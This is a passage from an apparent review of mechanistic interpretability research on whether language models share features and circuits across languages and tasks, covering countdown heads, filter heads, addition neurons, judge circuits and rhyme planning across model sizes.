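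The separation develops through the layers of a finished model, so it doesn't show that larger models, or models later in training, keep languages further apart. The languages could also still share a good deal. Suppose the activity at a token is the sum of two vectors, $c$ for the content and $l$ for the language. A classifier could identify the language perfectly from $l$, and a plot would show a separate cluster for each language, even if $c$ were identical in all of them. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are designed to separate $c$ from $l$, but Basirat's "features" are individual coordinates of the activity, which can mix the two.

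Evidence from the same 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM suggests that this happens in practice. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject. They patched one head at a time between prompts with different subjects, such as "I" and "he", and measured how much the verb ending changed to match. They used the results to map each head's importance in each language. In BLOOM, the maps for different languages tended to become more alike during training. So one model can keep languages in separate clusters and still use many of the same heads to conjugate their verbs.

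### Shared features that are not interchangeable

If a feature does the same job in two languages, its value in one should also work in the other. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with grade-school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. For each of five models, they kept only the problems that the model solved in all six languages, which left between 60 and 202. They then trained sparse autoencoders with at most 128 features active at once.

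When Gemma 3 4B was given the same problem in two languages, 87% to 96% of its active features overlapped, depending on the layer. The overlap was only 4% to 6% in Llama 3.2 3B and 1% to 17% in Phi-3-mini. Random sets of 128 features would share about 1%, so even Llama's overlap was above chance.

For the swap test, Bogdanov and Huang set each feature active in both languages to its value in the other language and left all other activity unchanged. They measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted, subtracted the shift caused by a comparable swap within one language, and divided the result by the number of features swapped.

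Gemma did much worse on this test than its overlap would suggest. Depending on the layer, the swap changed its most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases. Averaged over layers, the disruption per feature was about 0.014 in Gemma and 0.012 in Llama, although Gemma shared about 16 times as many features. The comparison is rough, because swapping more than 100 features at once may do more damage than the sum of smaller swaps. Bogdanov and Huang also matched positions by counting tokens back from the end of each solution, so they may sometimes have paired tokens from different steps.

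A control helps to explain Gemma's high overlap. At the layer tested, swapping in values from a different maths problem disrupted Gemma no more than swapping in values from the same problem in another language. About 90% of its features were active on both problems, so many of them probably have little to do with the particular calculation. In most of the other models and layers tested, values from the same problem disrupted the model less, which suggests that some shared features carry information about the problem.

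Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second set of autoencoders to produce similar features for the same problem in different languages. This training raised the similarity scores in nearly every layer. It made swaps less disruptive in all 25 of the Qwen3 layers they tested, but in none of Gemma's 16 and in fewer than half of Llama's and Phi's. Training representations to be more similar therefore does not necessarily identify parts that do the same work.

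The most consistently shared features marked things like the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces an answer, and were concentrated near the end of the reasoning. They are therefore weak evidence that the calculation itself is shared.

Models can develop similar representations even when they are trained separately. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. Their representations of translated sentences became more alike as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

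### Size, ability and training time

Few studies have compared enough model sizes to test the scale claim properly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found somewhat stronger and more stable overlap between languages in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B, but it looked at features for toxic text and, like the Haiku comparison, used only two sizes. Bogdanov and Huang compared Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B and found that sharing rose with depth in both, reaching 62% in the smaller model and 51% in the larger. Sharing differed far more between model families. Gemma and Phi were at opposite ends of the range, although they are about the same size.

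Gidi and colleagues studied 12 models and had the widest range of sizes within one family, with five BLOOM models from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. As size increased, the agreement heads became more similar across languages in some families, while in others the similarity levelled off or barely changed.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) discusses the possibility that larger models are not always more consistent across languages, because their larger vocabularies make languages easier to tell apart.

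A model's ability may predict how much it shares across languages better than its size does. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, examined 20 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they counted the neurons whose removal noticeably changed its output in all six languages tested. They divided this count by the average number of neurons per language that mattered for that language but not for all six. Among models of similar size from the same series, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, this ratio rose with each generation. Its average correlation with multilingual test scores was 0.92.

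Among models of the same size, the trend could come from better or more multilingual training data, but not from size. Some of the groups also contain only three models, so the correlation is less impressive than it looks. Still, Chen and colleagues found the same general relationship across families, and ablating the shared neurons badly damaged the models, while ablating random ones did little damage.

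Comparisons within one training run come closest to showing literal consolidation. One such comparison looked at the agreement heads in BLOOM. In another, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked individual features between checkpoints and found that multilingual models consolidate their grammatical features into ones that work across languages. This shows features merging, but the study leaves tracing whole circuits over training to future work.

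### From translations to plans

A model benefits immediately from using the same features for a word and its translations. Once it has a feature for smallness, connecting "petit" to that feature lets the model do everything with the French word that it can already do with "small", including finding its opposite. Brinkmann and colleagues also point out that one shared set of grammatical features takes fewer parameters than a separate set for every language.

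Planning tasks may offer no such shortcut. The couplet about the carrot and the sentence about financial records have almost no content in common, but a model might use the same procedure for both, selecting a later word and then choosing earlier words to fit it. It would then have to represent having a target word separately from which word that is and how the task selects it.

Translating the task is also a weak test of whether planning circuits are shared. In the English couplet, "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", but the French "lapin" does not rhyme with "l'attraper", so a French version would need a different target word. A model could use the same features for carrots and hunger in both languages and still find rhymes with separate machinery for each language.

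Languages can also share machinery because they need the same operation, as with the agreement heads that Gidi and colleagues found. Across six models, the maps of important heads had an average correlation of 0.59 between languages that conjugate their verbs, even though the verbs and endings differ. Languages that don't conjugate had much less in common with them. English was in between, and it became more like the conjugating languages specifically when its verbs need an ending, as in "she speaks". *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also found that syntactic mechanisms transfer more between languages with similar structures, including some with different scripts.

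This is better evidence for a shared planner than the overlap between translated paragraphs, because it suggests that models can reuse machinery when two tasks require the same operation on different material. But making a verb agree with its subject and finding an antonym are each a single step. If planning circuits follow the same pattern, they should share individual steps, such as choosing "a" or "an" to fit an upcoming word, well before they share the procedure that chooses that word.

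## Subroutines reused across tasks, and where reuse stops

If models share single steps before they share whole procedures, they should contain circuits that each do one small job for many tasks, and researchers have found several. One tracks how much of a sentence is left to write, another picks out the items in a list that fit a description, and another adds numbers. None of these circuits is a planner, though a planner could use them. Some take their target as an input, which retargetable search would have to do on a much larger scale.

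### Counting down to a target length

The subroutine closest to planning is a countdown. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found it in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They asked the model for sentences of a set length that ended in a set word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets of up to 10 words, the model almost always hit the length exactly, and at 24 words its median error was under four words.

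To find where the model keeps the target length, the researchers patched activity between prompts that ask for the same last word but different lengths. For example, the model might answer a 7-word request with "She studied the moon through her telescope" and a 10-word request with "She studied the moon through her old but trusty telescope". They would cut the longer sentence off after "her", copy in activity from the 7-word prompt at one token, and measure how much more likely the model was to produce "telescope" next. If "telescope" became much more likely, the copied activity carried the target length.

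They did this one layer at a time. At the token "-word", right after the number in the prompt, copying had a large effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none after that. So the length moves onto "-word" in the early layers, and layer 18 is the last to use it from there.

Some attention heads in layer 18 must therefore carry the length forward to the sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues measured how much each head in that layer carried from "-word" to each later token. Only three heads, which they named countdown heads, carried a noticeable amount. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end. Their combined output rose smoothly and peaked just before the target length, whether the target was long or short.

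The comparison between the current position and the target uses the ordinary machinery of attention. At the current token, a head computes a vector called a query, and at every earlier token it computes a vector called a key. The share of information it takes from token $i$ depends on how well the two match:

$$\text{weight}_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. In the countdown heads, the key represents a target length and the query represents how far the current string has got. As the numbers increase, both vectors move along curves, and the two curves line up. In two of the heads, the query for position 20 is most similar to the key for length 20 or thereabouts. The third head's queries match keys for somewhat longer lengths, which fits with its being active earlier. The heads therefore respond more strongly as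 the end approaches, without any separate step that subtracts one number from the other.

### Lengths that the prompt never states

The same heads may also work with lengths that the model must infer. If a prompt contains two random strings of 40 characters, each between backticks, the model predicts that a third will be about as long. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activity at the first two closing backticks with activity from prompts whose strings had only 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when the prompt contained the shorter strings.

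That is good causal evidence that the closing backtick stores the length of the string before it. It doesn't show that the countdown heads use this information, because other heads can read from the same token. The evidence for that link comes from comparing the countdown heads' keys, which all three heads share because Llama's heads share keys in groups of eight. The researchers compared the keys at "-word" in the sentence prompts with those at the end of random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one kind of prompt, they found the length in another kind whose key was most similar. These pairs fell close to a straight line, with $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. The slope acts as a conversion rate between units, such as words and characters.

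So stated and inferred lengths reach the countdown heads in much the same form. This evidence only shows that the representations are similar. Dunefsky and colleagues did not run the more direct test of switching off the three heads to see whether both sentences and strings run too long.

### Tweets, hashes and tables

To look for other uses, they built a probe, a direction in the model's activity that indicates some property of the text. The probe was the average attention output of layer 18 at a fixed distance from the end of the sentence, such as two words, minus the average at all other positions. They then ran it on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and on 5,000 chatbot conversations.

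The probe gave high scores near the end of tweets quoted in news articles, which were usually limited to 280 characters. Nothing in these articles marks where the tweet starts, so the model has to recognise the tweet before it can work out the limit. The probe also gave high scores near the end of DNA sequences, cells in plain-text tables, and SHA-256 hashes, which are file fingerprints that are always 64 characters long. It was also active in haikus and in a written-out series of coin tosses.

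These examples are suggestive, but much weaker evidence than the patching. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised the high-scoring texts, and the researchers then selected the ones they found interesting. Examples chosen this way are poor evidence of how often the probe is active where there is nothing to count. The probe also reads the combined output of every attention head in layer 18, so a high score could partly come from heads other than the three. Nobody intervened on the tweets or tables to test whether the model relies on the countdown there, so the causal evidence covers only stated lengths in sentences and inferred lengths in random strings.

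An earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found the same arrangement of curves in a different task, breaking lines of text at a fixed width. The two models were trained separately and share no parts, so this is a shared motif, not a reused circuit, but it suggests that training tends to produce this solution.

### What the countdown can aim for

Changing the length in the countdown changes when the model ends its sentence. This is a limited form of retargeting, since the same heads work with whatever number they receive. But the target can only be a quantity, not a word such as "rabbit". The heads only measure how near the end is, so some other part of the model has to find words that lead up to "telescope" in the space available.

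The patching experiment shows that the target length affects when the model writes "telescope", but it can't show how the model does this. The experiment used only pairs of prompts for which the model had written the same words up to the cut, so that the two runs were comparable. It therefore can't test whether the target length also shapes the words before "telescope", as backward planning requires.

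### Searching a list by any description

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts that give a list and then ask for certain items, such as the fruit. In some attention heads, the query at the end of the prompt represents the description ("is a fruit") and the keys represent what each item is, so the head attends to the items that fit. These are called filter heads, after the programming function that takes a list and a condition and returns the items that meet it.

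To test this, the researchers copied the queries of 79 heads from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then preferred the fruit in the new list. It still did so 80% of the time when the original list contained no fruit, so the copied queries must hold the description, not just an answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model search for either one, with a 65% success rate.

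Sen Sharma and colleagues located these heads using only types of object, but the heads also worked for finding a person by profession (84%). They worked less well for the country a landmark is in (58%) and for nationality (50%), and failed almost completely for rhyming words (4%). The heads seem to search by meaning, so a model that plans a couplet probably needs another mechanism to find its rhyme.

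The heads also generalize across some tasks but not others. They are needed for picking one item, the first match or the last match, and for a multiple-choice version. Switching off the heads located for each of these tasks cut accuracy from 100% to between 0.4% and 22.5%, while switching off the same number of random heads had little effect. But switching off the heads located for counting matches only reduced accuracy to 90%, and switching off those located for checking whether there was any match left it at 99%. Even among tasks that use the same heads, a description copied from a "first match" or "last match" prompt worked poorly in other tasks, perhaps because the query mixes the description with information about the task.

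Just moving the question in front of the list makes the model switch methods. It can then check each item as it reads and mark the ones that fit, so at the end it only has to look for the marks. The researchers confirmed this by planting a mark on an unrelated item, which the model then chose. With the question first, copying the queries had almost no effect.

Two prompts for the same task can lead the model to use different circuits, because it gets the information it needs at different times. A researcher who compares planning tasks using only one prompt format for each could easily mistake this effect of the prompt for a difference between the tasks.

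### Adding numbers to find a month

The clearest case of a shared subroutine is addition. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this instead of moving six steps around a circle, even though models represent the months as one.

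The researchers showed this by patching in both directions. Copying activity from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it answers ordinary questions about months. Copying from the August question into an unrelated sum made it output 14 or 114 in over 60% of cases. The extra hundred may appear because questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so the copied activity leaves that digit unspecified. Patching from sums also worked for weekdays and for hours on the 24-hour clock, with at least 40% accuracy for each.

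A single MLP block does most of the adding, and just 28 of its neurons, or about 0.2%, do most of the work. They represent the sum $n$ through several repeating patterns,

$$\left(\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right), \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100\}.$$

Each pair of values places $n$ on a circle, and $n$ goes around once each time it increases by $T$. With $T=10$, for example, 14 and 24 land on the same point because they have the same last digit, but they land on different points with $T=20$. The periods suit decimal numbers. None of them is 12 or 7, the periods one would expect if the model had learned separate arithmetic for months or weekdays.

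All 16 neurons that matter for months and all 15 that matter for weekdays are among the 28, as are all but one of those that matter for hours. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off every other neuron in the block left it at 86%. This is one of the few claims about shared circuits supported by evidence that the tasks have parts in common, that the parts are specific, and that the result computed in one task works in another.

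The experiment also suggests that the sharing ends before the model converts the total into a month. The model often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. But when Feucht and colleagues copied its activity on such questions into a sum, it gave the correct total (here, 30) 63% of the time. The shared step had worked, but the model had failed to turn 30 into the right month. They did not analyse how the model does that conversion, and they tested only questions that count forward.

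Lindsey and colleagues report similar reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that help the model do explicit sums are also active in unrelated text that requires the same addition without stating it, such as a citation in which the year can be calculated from the journal's volume number.

### Circuits that differ in one stage

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found evidence that two tasks can share most of a circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a small model by current standards. In one task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and has to answer "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. This figure counts only heads, so shared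 MLP blocks could not have inflated it.

In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer to the output. Between these steps, three heads in the names task signal the copying heads to ignore the repeated "Robert", whereas three different heads in the colours task signal what to copy.

GPT-2 Medium had an accuracy of only 49.6% on the colour task. The three heads that suppress a wrong name were active there too, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues made these heads and one related head act as they do with names, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from the name circuit. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap between the circuits, because it shows that a stage from one task can improve performance on the other.

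Judgement tasks also have circuits with a shared beginning and separate endings. People often use language models to grade text, and a model's grade can change with the answer format. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits for five kinds of judgement, including grammaticality and the tone of reviews, in five models. In Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two of these shared about half or more of their components.

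Within each kind of judgement, they also compared a circuit for ratings with one for labels such as "Yes" and "No". For grammaticality in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed contributed to both formats, 9 only to ratings and 5 only to labels. They call the part common to both formats the Latent Evaluator. In most of the models it consists almost entirely of MLP blocks, which circuits for unrelated tasks tend to share anyway. But the Latent Evaluator isn't just a set of parts required for every task. Ablating it destroyed the models' judgement, yet in four of the five models this did less harm to factual knowledge than ablating a random set of the same size and type, with one exception among the 20 comparisons.

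Transfer gave mixed results. Feldhus and colleagues copied the Latent Evaluator's activity from a prompt that had earned a top rating into one where the model would have answered "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it never did so more than a quarter of the time. They think the judgement itself is stable but the later, format-specific heads often fail to read it. In support of this, they found that steering a single direction worked better than copying the whole pattern. They acknowledge that a failed transfer could also mean that the supposedly shared part represents judgements differently in each format.

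### Tasks that stay mostly separate

All of these cases involve tasks that need the same operation. When researchers choose tasks for variety instead, they find much less sharing. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* covers ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks test linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject or giving the plural of an invented noun. The other five need facts or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved 85% of the model's performance.

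The median overlap between two tasks was 0.11. It was hardly higher between two tasks about form (0.15), and leaving out the connections common to every task only lowered the overall median to 0.10. Some tasks understandably overlapped more. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.43, and the box task, the coloured objects task and the gift-giving task overlapped by 0.27 on average. The last two are essentially the pair that shared 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium, but that doesn't mean the tasks overlap less in larger models, because one study counted connections and the other counted heads.

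Transfer between tasks was low too. Running one task on another's circuit recovered a median of 11% of performance when both tasks were about form, 14% when neither was, and 1% to 5% when only one was. Tasks in the same group therefore share some machinery, but most of it is specific to each task. In Llama-3 8B, the circuit for ordinary arithmetic did not overlap especially strongly with the one for judging which of two years is later, although both tasks involve numbers. A shared subject isn't enough for reuse, and calculations with months and weekdays can use the same neurons because both require addition.

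Important parts may also be less widely shared than minor ones. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) compared the attention heads involved in grammar, sums and arithmetic word problems in Gemma-9B. Grammar and sums shared many heads of minor importance, and sums and word problems shared more of the important ones, but each task's most important heads were largely its own. One limitation is that the paper measured importance by whether a simple classifier could still tell correct from incorrect examples using the model's final layer, rather than by the model's own answers.

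Instruction-following is a harder test for specialisation, because one might expect a general mechanism for obeying instructions. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six formatting instructions, including writing in capital letters, avoiding commas and adding a title. They compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copied the weights (the numbers set by training) of individual heads and neurons from the trained model into the base model, rather than copying activity. If copying a neuron's weights brings the base model's internal state closer to the trained model's, that neuron probably stores some of what the training added.

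All six instructions showed the same division of labour. Neurons in early layers store the response to the instruction, heads in the middle layers gather it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text. But the highest-ranked heads and neurons for different instructions had limited overlap. Sun and colleagues also copied in the 2,000 most important early neurons for one instruction and tested all six. The copied neurons usually helped most with the instruction they came from and partly helped with some others. The instructions therefore mostly share a motif, with only a little sharing of individual components.

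The result may understate or overstate the sharing among instructions in general, because the method found a strong enough signal for only six of a larger set. Planning circuits could easily turn out the same way, following the same outline for couplets and program code but using mostly different neurons.

### Whether reuse changes with size

Most of this evidence can't show a trend with size. The countdown, the addition neurons, and the results from GPT-2 Medium, Haiku and Gemma-9B each come from a single model. Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated some of their tests in Gemma-27B, but they did so to check that filter heads exist in other models. The comparison of linguistic form with facts and reasoning used five models from different families, so size is only one of many differences between them.

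Sun and colleagues studied Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters, though their main results are for the smallest. For each instruction, they compared two ways of finding its early neurons, and the average agreement was 0.35, 0.34 and 0.37, respectively. These figures show that the method gives steady results, but they don't measure sharing between instructions. The models also belong to different generations of Llama, and the largest is the oldest.

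Feldhus and colleagues tested two model sizes in each of two families, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3. The larger models used largely the same components across judgement tasks, but the connections between those components overlapped less, which the researchers attribute to larger models having several equivalent routes. Copying the Latent Evaluator's activity was less effective in Qwen2.5-14B than in Qwen2.5-7B on all five tasks. On sentence similarity, the success rate fell from 100% to 5%. In Gemma-3, the success rate on that task rose from 50% at 12 billion parameters to 97% at 27 billion. These opposite results support the researchers' conclusion that how separable the circuits are depends on architecture and not on size alone.

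*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of a trend. It studies mem0, a program that gives a chatbot long-term memory and calls a language model for three jobs. In the Write step, the model extracts facts from a conversation. In the Manage step, it decides whether to add a fact, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. In the Read step, it answers a question using the stored facts. Mao and colleagues traced transcoder features for each step in four Qwen-3 models and compared the 30 most recurrent.

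Two lists of 30 that share $k$ features have a Jaccard overlap of $k/(60-k)$, so the published overlaps can be turned back into numbers of shared features:

| Qwen-3 model | Write and Read | Write and Manage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.132 (7 features) | 0.071 (4 features) |
| 4 billion | 0.154 (8 features) | 0.071 (4 features) |
| 8 billion | 0.111 (6 features) | 0.053 (3 features) |
| 14 billion | 0.091 (5 features) | 0.000 (none) |

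Each layer has 163,840 features, so two such lists would share almost none by chance. Write and Read therefore have something in common at every model size, while the small overlap between Write and Manage disappears at 14 billion parameters. The overlaps shrink from 4 billion parameters onwards, whereas they should grow if larger models generally merged their circuits.

The fall is only three or four features, though, and there are other explanations for it. Larger models seem to spread the same work over more features. In the 4-billion-parameter model, ablating the top 100 Write features had hardly more effect than ablating the top 10, but at 8 billion it had 60% more effect. A list of 30 therefore covers less of the circuit in a larger model, and two circuits could share just as much outside their lists. The figures for the smallest model are also doubtful, because ablating its Write and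 Read features did no more damage than ablating random ones, so they may not form working circuits. In Gemma-3, the overlap between Write and Read instead rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.277 at 4 billion. All of these figures leave out attention heads, which the tracing method holds fixed.

Write and Read mainly share a cluster of late-layer features, which appears in models with at least 4 billion parameters. The cluster isn't specific to memory software, since the base model already uses it to tie its output to information in the prompt. Both steps need to do this because Write extracts facts from a conversation and Read extracts answers from stored facts. The Manage step in mem0 only chooses one of four actions and doesn't use the cluster. In A-MEM, another memory program, the corresponding step also rewrites stored notes, and the cluster's most recurrent feature ranks first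 among that step's features in the 8-billion-parameter model.

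## How models plan a rhyme, and how this changes with size

Researchers have tested rhyming in more models than any other planning task, often with the same kind of couplet, so if models moved towards one common way of planning as they grew, the trend should be easiest to find here. Larger models do rhyme better, and the coming rhyme is easier to read from their activity at the end of the first line. But models of similar size use that information in different ways.

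### The starving rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit behind "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet and found an important part of it at the line break, although they had expected improvisation. Features for the rhyme were active on the final "it" of "grab it". These features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which then activated features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit".

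To find out where the planned word matters, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening on one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

The planned word also affects the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from "like" in "like a starving rabbit" and found that the same "rabbit" features were promoting features for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote a phrase that led to "habit" instead. This evidence meets both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning.

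They then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so Haiku can be retargeted to a word that its rhyming features would not have produced, though this result covers only the last word of a line of verse.

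It is less clear how often Haiku plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their transcoder lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or Haiku doesn't always plan. The 70% success rate shows that Haiku can use a target someone supplies, but not how often it chooses one itself. The test of different tokens used only features for whole words, so it could have missed a second route that carries the sound of "grab it" straight to the end of the next line.

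### Steering 23 open models

Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Their method needs no transcoder. They took ten rhyme families (sets of words that all rhyme, such as "king" and "ring") and had Claude write 105 first lines for each. From 85 of these lines, they computed the average activity $\bar{x}$ at one token. To push a model from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, they added

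$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

to its activity at that token alone. The token was either the last word of the first line or the line break, and for each model they used the token and layer where steering worked best.

After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, the steered rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. It appeared much less often only in the models that were worst at rhyming to begin with.

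A new last word is evidence of forward planning at most, so Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test to look for backward planning. Suppose a model has written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model finish the second line again. If the model originally wrote that line to lead up to an "-ick" word, it should still produce one fairly often, even without a first line to rhyme with. Every model did so more often than chance.

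The topic of the first line is unlikely to fully explain this result. A first line about the night does make "light" a natural ending for the second, but steered lines led back to their new rhyme at close to the normal rate, even though their first lines had been written for a different rhyme.

However, the build-up may be quite short. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues looked at points in the second line where steering greatly changed the model's predictions. At one point, the model favoured "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it, and at another, steering changed "in vain" to "quite sick". Two attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Copying just their activity from the steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the change across four couplets. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the next word only towards the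 end of the line, which looks more like planning a closing phrase than a whole line.

The open models also seem to plan for a sound more than for a particular word. Maar and colleagues gave two of them a first line ending in "tight" and tried to steer the next line to end in either "night" or "light". They could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge with size. This is plausible, but the evidence is a small experiment with two models from different generations.

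They conclude more broadly that implicit planning, their term for latent planning, is "a universal mechanism" present in models from 1 billion parameters up. Their evidence also includes tests with simple questions. Steering a model from the answer "eye" to "heart" at the end of a question made it write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This held in all 23 models. But the heads that carry the rhyme contributed little to answering questions, so "universal" describes the models' behavior, not a circuit shared by the two tasks.

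A stricter test did not find planning in a small model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted the model as planning only if it had a feature for a later word and suppressing that feature changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word. No feature met all these conditions. Some features in the circuit responded to speech sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and the two groups seemed to combine to produce "habit" only at the last step. The test only checks for planned words, so it could miss a planned sound. Still, the result shows that a correct rhyme is poor evidence of planning.

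### Reading the rhyme at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested separately whether the coming rhyme can be read from the model at the line break and whether the model uses it there. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers, were trained to predict the word that would end the second line. One probe used the model's activity at the line break, and another used its activity at the first token of the second line. If the line break had no special role, the second probe should do at least as well, because that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe did better at every size, and its advantage in accuracy rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it had no clear advantage in models of up to 8 billion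 parameters, but it did in the largest model of each family.

As a control, Ma and Rui used probes to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text, which is about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme in the couplets. The probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is, so the information in the couplets isn't just something that models always carry about upcoming text.

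*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a more direct way to read such plans, by turning a model's activity into written explanations. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the explanations show Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and larger model than Haiku, planning to end a couplet on "rabbit". Like a probe's prediction, such an explanation needs an intervention to back it up.

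If attention heads copy the sound of a line's last word to the line break, a probe will find it there even if no later computation uses it.

### Testing whether the model uses it

Ma and Rui tested whether a model uses its internal activity to choose a rhyme by patching that activity between pairs of prompts. The first lines in each pair differed only in the last word, such as "doom" and "dread". They patched one token at a time and counted how often the "doom" prompt then led to a rhyme with "dread". One successful patch produced a line that ended in "a creaking bed". They used five pairs of prompts and drew 20 samples for each.

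In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word of the first line worked well in the early layers but rapidly lost its effect around layer 30 of 62. Over the same layers, patching the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it produced the new rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because results for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui use the term "handoff" for the rhyme's shift from depending on the last word to depending on the line break.

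They found no handoff in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. In both, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word was effective throughout. They also patched all layers of a token at once, with these results:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
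| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The influence of the last word rises steadily with size in Qwen3, but in the other two families it is already high by 3 or 4 billion parameters. The influence of the line break doesn't rise gradually in any family. In Gemma-3 it is absent at 12 billion parameters and strong at 27 billion, even though the probe's advantage had been growing since the smallest model. The models' use of the information therefore didn't increase in step with how well the probe could read it.

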